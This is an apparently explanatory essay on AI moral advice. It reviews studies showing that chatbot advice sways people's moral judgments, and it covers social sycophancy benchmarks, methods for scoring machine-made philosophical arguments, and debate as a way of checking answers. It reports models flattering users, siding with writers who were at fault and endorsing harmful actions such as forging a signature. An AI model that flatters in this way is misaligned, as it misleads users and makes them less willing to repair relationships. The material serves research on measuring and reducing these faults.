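In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023) asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They changed only the wording of the question, but some answers were in favour and others against. They then showed each participant one answer, credited either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser, and asked for a judgment on the Switch or Footbridge version of the trolley problem.

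The participants' judgments followed the advice in both cases, and in Footbridge the advice reversed the majority verdict. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. When the researchers asked participants whether they would have judged the same way without advice, 80% said yes. But the researchers had assigned the advice at random, so accurate estimates of what people would have thought without it should have been about the same in every group. In nearly every comparison, the estimates differed with the advice as much as the actual judgments did.

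The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the rest could not correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The excluded participants had probably paid less attention, so the effect on a casual reader may be smaller.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, the same team (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) repeated the Footbridge experiment with 1,269 people to test whether the chatbot's arguments accounted for its influence. Half saw the advice with its reasons, and the other half saw only the recommendation. The table gives the share who then thought it right to push the man.

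| Source named | Told to push, with reasons | Told to push, no reasons | Told not to push, with reasons | Told not to push, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |

None of the differences between advice with and without reasons was statistically significant. But people who followed ChatGPT's advice did find it more plausible when it came with reasons, rating its plausibility at 4.31 out of 6, compared with 3.49 when it did not.

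Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. A more charitable explanation is that the arguments about Footbridge are easy to think of, so a bare recommendation was enough to remind people of them. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. It also had no group without advice, but most people in other studies say that pushing is wrong, so the advice to push probably moved more people than the advice not to.

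In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. Some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, resisted both kinds of advice. Maya's decision may be one of these if she is angry with Ben.

People also think well of the moral advice AI systems give. In 2025 Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in *The New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. These ratings measure people's impressions of the advice, and people may rate a reply highly because it is pleasant to read.

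### Why models flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. Early tests looked for agreement with plainly false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Questions like Maya's have no such answer to check against, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, look for what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's "face". The sociologist Erving Goffman used "face" to mean the image of themselves that people want to keep up in front of others.

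A reply can protect a user's self-image by approving of them or by failing to challenge them. When a man wrote that he had spent part of a two-year relationship pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed, GPT-4o replied that he had done nothing wrong and seemed to have "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. A reply can even flatter by disagreeing, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the reply is "You did what's right for you".

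In ELEPHANT's collection of 3,027 requests for advice, models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. Models accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88% of replies, compared with 60% for people. Framing matters most for someone examining their values. If Maya asks how to make Ben see that lives matter more than roofs, a model that replies with a helpful list of suggestions accepts her assumption that he is the one who needs to change.

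Post-training explains part of this, because it favours the answers raters prefer. Cheng and colleagues examined pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice in datasets that developers use for post-training. Of the answers raters preferred, 38% validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of those they rejected. Raters also slightly preferred answers that hedged.

Training can magnify even small gaps like these. If two answers are otherwise equal and raters choose the flattering one 55% of the time, a model trained only to win such comparisons does best by flattering everyone, just as a model predicting survey answers does best by always guessing the majority answer.

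OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 after public complaints that the model flattered people. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) treats the episode as a warning that developers without suitable tests may notice flattery only after release.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in every post the researchers chose, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of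 harmful actions, including pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The researchers then ran three experiments, two of which had appeared in a 2025 preprint, with 2,405 Americans. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up the chatbot either to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, or to disapprove.

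People rated how much they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7. In the live conversations, those who got approval rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who got criticism, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 2.04 and 1.45 points in one experiment. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

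People also rated the approving replies as better in quality and were more willing to come back for advice. They trusted the approving chatbot more and often called it "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that varied the stated source, the effect was stronger among people who believed the responder was objective. Approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

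The researchers compared approving replies with disapproving ones because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference could therefore come from criticism doing good rather than flattery doing harm. Maya might also take a Socratic assistant's series of neutral questions as agreement. The experiments measured participants' intentions after one exchange, not whether they later apologised to anyone. Reddit readers' votes are not a moral authority, although the researchers report similar results with judgments from paid online workers.

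The 51% figure suggests how much weight Maya should give a favourable reply. Suppose a chatbot tells 51% of people who are in the wrong that they did nothing wrong, and tells 95% of people who are in the right the same thing (the 95% is invented). If Maya thinks there is a 50% chance that she is in the wrong, a favourable reply should lower that probability only to about 35%. Being told she was in the wrong should raise it from 50% to about 91%, so criticism from a flattering adviser is much stronger evidence than approval.

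### The same quarrel told three ways

Cheng and colleagues built a test for ELEPHANT that does not depend on who was really at fault. They took 1,591 forum posts whose writers readers had cleared, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. The models then had to answer whether the narrator was in the wrong. On average they cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. The figures for single models ranged widely:

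| Model | Pairs in which it cleared both sides |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 15% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 22% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 68% |

GPT-5 was the newest of the 11 models, and OpenAI had claimed at its release that it minimised sycophancy. It did much better than GPT-4o on this test, but it accepted about 95% of unsupported assumptions such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", more than any other model. Companies have released many models since, so these figures don't describe the latest ones.

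Some of the 48% may not be flattery. The models could answer only that the narrator was or was not in the wrong, so a model that would have blamed neither person had to answer that each was not in the wrong. GPT-4o may also have added excuses when it wrote the other person's side of the story.

Maya can run a version of this test that avoids both problems:

1. She lists the facts that she and Ben would both accept: what she said about the loan, when he found out, what he had already spent, and what she did with the money.
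2. She writes the story three times from that list. In the first she is the narrator, in the second Ben is, and in the third a stranger describes a sister and a brother. Each version contains every fact and leaves out words like "selfish" and "betrayed".
3. She gives each version to the chatbot in a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats turned off. She asks who was more at fault and allows four answers: the sister, the brother, both equally, or neither.
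4. She repeats each version five times, because answers can vary by chance. She takes the most common verdict for each version and counts how many of the two retellings changed the verdict she got as herself.

Suppose the chatbot blames Ben in four of five runs when Maya is the narrator, and blames Maya in all five when Ben is. Maya should ignore these verdicts because they depend on who is asking. If the chatbot blames her in the stranger's version, she has some reason to take that verdict seriously. If it instead blames whoever is telling the story, that suggests it is overcorrecting for flattery. If the answers within one version are split three to two, the verdict is little better than chance.

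Testing a chatbot on a single quarrel cannot show that it is safe to trust. A model that clears both sides in 22% of quarrels will pass on any one of them 78% of the time. If Maya tries ten old quarrels of similar difficulty, the model has only about an 8% chance of passing all ten. Even a model that passes may be wrong in the same way every time, because the test measures only consistency. Maya may also leave out something that only Ben remembers, so it is best if Ben writes his own version.

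A chatbot can also give a steady first verdict and then weaken or abandon it when the user pushes back, which is why *FIGS* (2026) criticises ELEPHANT for scoring single replies. Maya can check for this by replying "I don't agree", without giving a reason, and seeing whether the verdict changes. She should also try this with verdicts in her favour. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* reports that sycophancy in moral judgments was asymmetric, with strongly positive prompts having little effect or even the opposite effect.

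### How well the countermeasures work

Asking a model not to flatter works badly. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating and less indirect, among other things, the models stopped supporting people altogether, even where support was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" made them go to one extreme or the other. For example, GPT-4o validated people's feelings more often than it had without the instruction, but almost never accepted their framing.

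Asking for two opposite perspectives worked better. In posts whose writers were in the wrong, GPT-4o had accepted the writer's framing 34 percentage points more often than people did, and this request cut the gap to 16 points. Cheng and colleagues worry that users may not want two opposing views on a sensitive subject, but someone examining their own values presumably does.

Retelling the story in the third person, a popular remedy, removes most of the sympathy. GPT-4o validated both sides of the same conflict in 69% of pairs before the change and 29% after. But the share of pairs in which it cleared both sides of blame fell only from 40% to 35%, and for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B it did not fall at all. This is probably because changing "I" to "she" doesn't change which details the narrator chose to mention. Maya's stranger therefore has to work from the agreed list of facts.

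Developers can also reduce flattery through training. Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of answers, marking the one that matched people's behaviour as better. The model then validated people less often than human advisers did, but similar training against accepting the user's framing had little effect. Separate training on values such as honesty and responsibility reduced the share of conflicts in which a model cleared both sides of blame, to 23% in the best case.

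Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may also flatter less. Wang found this for DeepSeek R1 on ELEPHANT's two-sided test in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, though one model is weak evidence.

*FIGS* identifies a drawback of judging these efforts by ELEPHANT's scores, which count warmth as sycophancy. Its researchers tested replies from a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, written to be as cold as ELEPHANT's scoring could reward. ELEPHANT rated the replies free of sycophancy, but most failed a separate check on whether they acknowledged people's feelings appropriately. A kind reply can still tell Maya that she owes Ben an apology. If Maya is like the participants in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, tone mattered little to her judgment. Warm, human-sounding approval and neutral, machine-like approval changed their views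 of who was right by about the same amount.

Telling people that advice comes from a machine does not protect them from its influence either. Krügel and colleagues found this for trolley cases. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found it for quarrels, where people rated a reply lower when they thought an AI system had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

Krügel and colleagues suggested that chatbots should set out the arguments for each side of a moral question and decline to take sides. They noted that ChatGPT had since begun doing this for the trolley problem, but a chatbot may not identify an everyday question as a moral one. They also suggested that users ask for alternative arguments. Maya could write down her verdict first, then ask for the best case Ben could make, and see afterwards whether she had changed her mind.

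### Moral deference

Suppose the chatbot passes every test and tells Maya that she wronged Ben. If she believes this only because the chatbot said so, she is practising moral deference. Many philosophers are uneasy about this, even when the belief is true. Alison Hills argues that moral understanding matters as well as true belief. On her account, understanding includes being able to explain why an act is wrong and to reach the right conclusion in similar cases. Maya might apologise to Ben, but if he asked what she was sorry for, she could only repeat what she had read. She would be no better prepared the next time a promise conflicts with a good cause.

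David Enoch has defended deference on the ground that our moral mistakes harm other people. Suppose Maya is right about her own quarrels 60% of the time and an adviser is right 80% of the time. If she relies on her own judgment, she doubles the chance of a mistake, from 20% to 40%, and Ben is among the people a mistake would harm. She also has a stake in this quarrel, and most people accept that nobody should be the judge in their own case.

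Enoch's argument requires Maya to have good reason to think the adviser is more reliable than she is. She can't check its record as she could a weather forecaster's, because there is no agreed list of right answers to quarrels. But she can sometimes show that an adviser is unreliable. If a chatbot is equally likely to answer yes or no to the same question, as ChatGPT may nearly have been with the trolley problem in 2022, it will be right half the time whatever the truth is, and Maya would do better on her own. If it agrees with whoever is asking, she learns nothing from its verdict.

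She can also look again because of the verdict, without adopting it. If the chatbot's reason is that Ben had already paid a deposit to the roofer because of what she said, she can check the fact and judge for herself whether it matters. Once she sees why it does, she no longer depends on the chatbot's word. People use a perceptive friend's advice in the same way, and doing so removes most of the objection to deference.

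It assumes, however, that people know when they are deferring, and they can defer to a chatbot without realizing it. Most participants in the first trolley experiment believed that they would have reached the same verdict without the advice. In the second, people followed advice just as readily when it came without reasons.

### Losing moral skill

Even good advice might do harm over time if moral judgment is a skill that needs practice. People learn to see a quarrel from the other side, to notice a promise they had not thought of as one, and to apologise, partly by having to do these things without help. An adviser that does these things for them each time leaves fewer chances to learn. The Nautilus interview makes the same criticism of advisers that apply the user's values, which suggest the best course of action but do not improve the person's capacity to decide.

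Giubilini and Savulescu could reply that their adviser mainly takes over fact-gathering, and that finding out which bin goes to the recycling plant is not a moral skill. Its questions would also make people put their values into words, which many have never done. Lara's reply is to build an assistant that exercises the user's judgment. Both replies are reasonable, but they defend particular designs, and most people use general chatbots. In the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, approving replies made people less willing to apologise, yet people preferred them, so a company that depends on returning users has little reason to offer Socratic questions instead.

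These experiments don't show how much skill people lose, because each measured participants shortly after a single exchange. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to a chatbot that gives verdicts, a Socratic chatbot or no chatbot for several months, and then ask them all to judge new quarrels without help.

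## Judging machine-made moral arguments without an answer key

Researchers testing whether months with a Socratic chatbot made people better at judging quarrels would have to grade those judgments without an answer key. A philosopher who asks a model for ten objections to Singer has the same difficulty deciding which ones to keep. Programmers can run a program and mathematicians can check a proof, but nobody can look up whether the rich must give to famine relief. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call such questions conceptual, meaning that nobody could realistically look up the answers and there is no widely accepted method for settling them, but people can still make progress on them by considering arguments.

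There are also more and more arguments to judge. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research, and says journals already receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality.

### Scoring the argument instead of the conclusion

Cooper and colleagues propose grading arguments in context, without grading their conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that it clashes with our judgments about trolley cases, or that it has problems when the amount of happiness is infinite. Someone who has no idea whether utilitarianism is true can still see that both objections are sensible and that the first is more central. If Alice had limited her claim to finite cases, the second would be almost irrelevant. If she had already discussed the trolley cases, simply mentioning them again would be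 a weak reply.

One argument for this approach is that few big philosophical debates have ended, yet both sides often agree on which arguments matter. This is modest evidence, because two philosophers can agree that an argument is important and disagree about whether it works. A better test is whether people who rate the same arguments give them similar scores.

The dataset contains short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and people's ratings of the critiques. Each rating has seven scores between 0 and 1.

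| Score | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument? |
| Single issue | Does it keep to one point? |
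| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

To get the overall score, the rater first multiplies centrality by strength. A product of 0.25 means that someone who had found the position compelling should lower their credence in it by a quarter. The rater then adjusts for insight, clarity and mistakes. A perfect refutation in a muddled, error-filled text might get 0.5.

Several of the scoring rules keep fluent writing from earning undeserved credit. Saying that most philosophers reject a view adds nothing to a critique's strength score. A complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" is dead weight unless the critique names them. Pointing out that a policy may have downsides also earns nothing, because anyone who defends a policy already knows that. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. Adding a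 bad argument to a good one lowers the correctness score but not the strength score, since the good argument still works.

### A bad critique that scored 0.9

One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible. Slightly reworded, the argument runs:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
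2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look like statements of fact. One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and someone who believes that nobody ought to do anything could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

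According to another critique, the "ought" is hidden in premise 2. The argument works only if premise 2 implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The same three raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. The model wrote that premise 1 describes a belief and is grammatically a statement of fact. This is why the critique fails, but the model then wrote that the content of the belief introduces an "ought", called this a well-known fallacy, and gave the critique full marks for correctness. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical mistake, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Including worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

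### How far the raters agreed

The dataset has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, AI safety, philosophy of mind and politics. Most of the positions came from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. Models wrote about half of the critiques, and the researchers picked some of these because the best model judges disagreed about them. Six people rated the critiques, but Emery Cooper rated 946 of them and the next most active rater did 211, so a model that scores well agrees mostly with her.

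Other people's ratings suggest that her scores are not just a matter of taste. On a measure that combines all seven scores, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from her first scores by 0.139 on the critiques they had both rated, and two other raters' differed by 0.159 and 0.151. GPT-5, the best model in the study, differed from her more, by 0.204 to 0.211 on the same three sets of critiques.

The researchers also ran a small test in which four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences, with instructions to change a score only because of the argument, not because others disagreed. Two more people rated some of the critiques. Each person's ratings were initially between 0.08 and 0.13 away from the final average, and within 0.07 of it after the discussions. The raters came to agree closely on the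 strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. Meetings that long can wear people down whatever the instructions, so the later figure may overstate how much of the agreement came from the arguments.

Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the view that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. According to the critique, it is odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four raters gave the critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. It relies on an intuition, so its score depends on whether the rater shares that intuition. Most disagreements, though, were about what a text meant. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more about intuitions, and six people who know each other's work are probably more alike than philosophers in general.

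Raters' standards can also change over time. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a study that followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years as they assessed anonymised philosophical answers. As the scholars became more familiar with generative AI, they gave it more credit for formal competence but drew sharper boundaries around what counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned not to mistake fluent prose for such thinking, or they may have raised their standards because a machine had met the old ones. Written definitions for each score make it easier to tell which happened, because raters can score old answers again under the same definitions.

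### How well models judge

The main measure of a model's judgment uses pairs of critiques of the same position. If the model puts a pair in the same order as Cooper, it makes no error. If it reverses them, the error is the difference between her two scores, and if it rates them equally, the error is half that difference. The researchers average the errors for each position and then across positions. Reversing the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument would be an error of 1, while reversing two critiques that Cooper rated 0.45 and 0.43 would be an error of only 0.02.

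| Judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Random ratings should get about half of the total right, so a judge that got every pair backwards would score about 0.35. GPT-5's error score was a little under a quarter of that. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones. The researchers had not assumed they would, because training a model to please its users or to avoid questioning accepted ideas could make it a worse judge of philosophy.

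The pairwise measure ignores inflated scores. Claude Opus 4 could give the bad Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9 and the good one 0.95 without any penalty. The combined measure, which the researchers also used to compare raters, does penalise this. Half of its weight is on the overall score, a fifth on centrality times strength, and the rest on the other scores. Compared with Cooper's ratings, Opus 4's error on the bad critique is

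0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73

Its average error across the dataset was 0.242.

The most surprising result is that extra reasoning barely helped. Claude Opus 4.1 had an error of 0.086 with extended reasoning and 0.090 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with it (0.112 against 0.098), and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did the same either way. Nearly all of these differences are well within the margins of error. The prompt asked every model to think step by step, so the test compared some reasoning with more reasoning. The researchers' best guess is that companies train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and that the skill does not carry over to conceptual questions.

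The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have released several stronger ones since. The researchers already thought that the top models were getting close to expert performance. They also warn that a judge could get many pairs right just by recognising writing styles, because the model-written critiques in the dataset are mostly weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Rewriting both critiques in each pair in the same style before scoring them would test for this.

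### Checklists for a good answer

In other tests, experts write down in advance what a good answer should contain. MoReBench (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 moral dilemmas. Philosophers wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each, and a model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. For Maya's quarrel with her brother, one criterion might be that the answer considers whether Ben had already spent money because of her promise. Leading models' answers captured only about 60% to 75% of the rubrics.

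Zhu and Lazar argue that the test is mostly at fault. No sensible answer to a dilemma mentions everything that might be relevant. When they asked three leading models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had, the rubrics covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those criteria to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

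The result for the lists is less impressive than it looks. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Llama's ordinary answers scored far lower. If a small model can match the leading ones, the task probably tests whether a model can recall relevant considerations. Zhu and Lazar call weighing considerations a more advanced ability than listing them. Their point about the criteria is more damaging to MoReBench. But general criteria are easier to meet, so some of the 18.4 points would have appeared even if the original criteria had been reasonable.

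A checklist can also miss the kind of mistake that Opus 4 made. An answer to Maya can mention the promise, the children and Ben's deposit, and still take a bad step in reasoning from them to its verdict. MoReBench includes criteria for a clear and logical process, but another language model applies them and may miss the bad step too.

In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) introduce AMAeval, a test that scores the steps. They built it to find out whether language models could work as moral assistants of the kind that Giubilini and Savulescu or Lara and Deckers describe. They argue that scoring verdicts alone is not enough, because a model that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons will be unreliable on the next case. In their framework, a model starts with abstract values such as loyalty, works out what each one requires in the situation, and checks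 the likely consequences of each option against those requirements. For Maya, loyalty might require her not to cancel the loan after Ben has paid the roofer. Checking her options against that requirement can be close to deduction, but the requirement itself can't be derived from "loyalty" by logic alone.

The researchers tested only open models, and the results varied considerably. The models were weakest at abductive reasoning, which looks for the most plausible explanation or interpretation rather than deducing what the premises already imply. Proof checkers can help only with deduction, so they won't solve this problem.

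### Reasoning or the sound of it

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that much of what models write about morality is imitation. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including the trolley problem, a broken promise, and the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug his dying wife needs. They then had language models sort more than 600 answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Answers at the lowest stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, those at the middle stages to social expectations and rules, and those at the highest to abstract principles.

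About half of human adults reason mainly at stage 4, and about a fifth at stages 5 and 6. The models gave 86% of their answers at stages 5 and 6, and only 10% at stage 4. Each model stayed at nearly the same stage for every dilemma, and asking it to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism". They hypothesize that post-training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that produces it in people.

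Most of these findings have a simpler explanation. Models learn from books and articles as well as everyday talk, and raters reward careful answers, so a model might write like an educated essayist whether or not its arguments are good. A professional philosopher would probably also score at stage 5 or 6 on all six dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues say that each model gave logically indistinguishable answers to different dilemmas, but their evidence is that the answers had similar stage scores. Two answers can both appeal to human dignity and still make different arguments.

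Their best evidence is that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had some of the largest gaps, and the largest models trained for reasoning had the smallest. A mismatch between the reasons and the choice would be a fault in an argument. But Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their choices. Heinz could steal the drug either because he fears his wife's family or because life matters more than property, so it is unclear what a low-stage choice would be. A more direct test would give a reader the model's reasons without its verdict, ask which verdict the reasons support, and compare the reader's answer with the model's.

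### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge may notice a flaw more easily if somebody else points it out. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having AI systems debate in front of a judge who knows less than they do. This is a way of checking an answer, unlike Maya's staged debate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simple version of debate. One model proposed an answer, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a program can check.

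Adding a critic improved the judge's accuracy in three of the five pairings of models, by between 7 and 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. The improvement came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of trusting them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing beyond a single independent critique. The conditions are still a hypothesis because there were only five pairings, and nobody yet knows whether they hold for questions whose answers are harder to check.

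Both conditions are harder to meet in ethics. We can't know that the critic is better than the judge without knowing which answers are right. Human ratings like Cooper's could stand in for an answer key, but then the debate can be no better than the ratings. The judge can check some of the critic's claims, such as the objection that Singer never assumes utilitarianism, by looking in the essay. But if the critic says that Lisa may sometimes go to the theatre, the judge can only compare that verdict with its own. Debate should therefore help most with misreadings, missing premises and cases that do not fit the principle they are meant to test.

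Cooper and colleagues also raise the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a long argument contains a mistake that even an honest critic cannot find, so the judge hears no good reason to reject it. They expect this problem to be at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere, and it is one reason for their clarity score.

### Persuasive arguments and judges that agree

Many studies of machine-written arguments measure how many people change their minds. Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models were more persuasive than people who had an incentive to persuade. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues in which people preferred models' moral judgments to those of humans and could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance. Neither result shows that the arguments were sound.

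A writer's skill at persuasion can make a reader's conviction weaker evidence that an argument is good. In an invented example, a clumsy writer convinces 60% of readers when the argument is good and 20% when it is bad, while a skilled writer convinces 90% and 80%. A reader who starts at 50% should think the argument 75% likely to be good if the clumsy writer convinces them, but only about 53% likely if the skilled writer does. Elasky and colleagues found something similar in model judges. When a proposer defended its answer without a critic, the judge agreed more often, whether the answer was right or wrong.

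Researchers often treat agreement among several model judges as a sign that their scores are reliable. Kasat and colleagues did so with three judges when they sorted answers into stages. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is unsafe. In one part of the study, five models rated answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, and three people also rated each answer. The table gives the correlations between pairs of raters.

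| What they rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two, the models agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. Someone who saw only the first column would miss this problem. The gap was smaller for whether the answer did the task, which raters could check. Combining several model judges did not help, because their average moved towards the models' shared view. If every judge likes confident, well-organised prose a little too much, averaging cancels their individual quirks but not the shared preference. The study did not cover moral arguments, but rating an argument's strength is probably more like rating acceptability than like checking whether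 an answer did the task.

### A scoring procedure

Someone with a handful of machine-written objections can use the same ideas on a small scale:

1. Write out the position as numbered steps, together with the replies its author has already given.
2. Put all the objections into the same plain style, remove any sign of who wrote them, and shuffle them. Add one objection of your own that you are sure is good, and one that sounds impressive and is bad.
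3. For each objection, name the step it attacks in one sentence. If you cannot, give it 0.
4. Score centrality and strength from 0 to 1 and multiply them. Write down separately any claim in the objection that is false, since a true point can sit beside it.
5. Ask a model from a different company for the best reply to each objection. Check the reply against the text, and change your score only if you can say what you had missed.
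6. Have another person score the objections without seeing your numbers. Then discuss every difference larger than 0.3.

Suppose you have three objections to Singer's strong principle and want to know whether a model could score the next fifty. The first is Timmerman's case of Lisa. The second, which Singer answered in his essay, is that we owe more to people near us because we can help them better. The third is an eloquent paragraph saying that most philosophers reject Singer's conclusion.

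| Objection | Centrality | Strength | Your score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Nearness | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Most philosophers disagree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The model orders two of the three pairs correctly and reverses the last two objections, which you scored 0.2 apart. Its average error is 0.2/3, or about 0.07. The average gap between your scores is 0.4, so a random judge's average error would be about 0.2. The model beats chance here, but it gave credit to an appeal to authority and may do so again whenever one is well written. Three pairs are far too few to rely on, so you would need to score several dozen objections to different positions yourself before trusting the model with the rest.

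Repeating the test with irrelevant details added is also useful. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. If a sad story about Lisa's childhood raises the model's score for her case, the model is responding to something other than the argument.

If two raters still disagree after talking, it is better to keep both scores and record the intuition that separates them. Averaging 0.35 and 0.78 would make the argument about the two people without legs look middling, when one rater found it fairly weak and the other found it strong.

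## Using AI in philosophical research, publishing and teaching

Besides scoring objections, philosophers have to review the literature, write papers, get them through peer review and, usually, teach. They now use language models for all of these tasks. Most of the evidence about how well the models do them comes from the tools' makers, individual users and a few small studies.

### Searching the literature

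Suppose Maya wants to turn her doubts about Singer's principle into a paper. Philosophers have discussed how much morality can demand, what we owe our families and when we may break a promise, but mostly in separate debates. An encyclopedia may have no entry on how these questions connect, and a chatbot may cite articles that do not exist.

In *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, Himmelreich and Meyer present PhilLit, a free tool they announced in February 2026 that runs on Anthropic's Claude. The user types in a topic. One copy of Claude divides it into areas, others search academic databases such as PhilPapers and CrossRef for papers in each area, and two more plan and write an overview of 3,000 to 4,000 words, arranged by debates and positions. The tool then checks every title, author, year and page number against bibliographic records and deletes whatever it can't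 confirm. A reference may therefore lack a volume number, but according to the tool's makers, it won't be made up.

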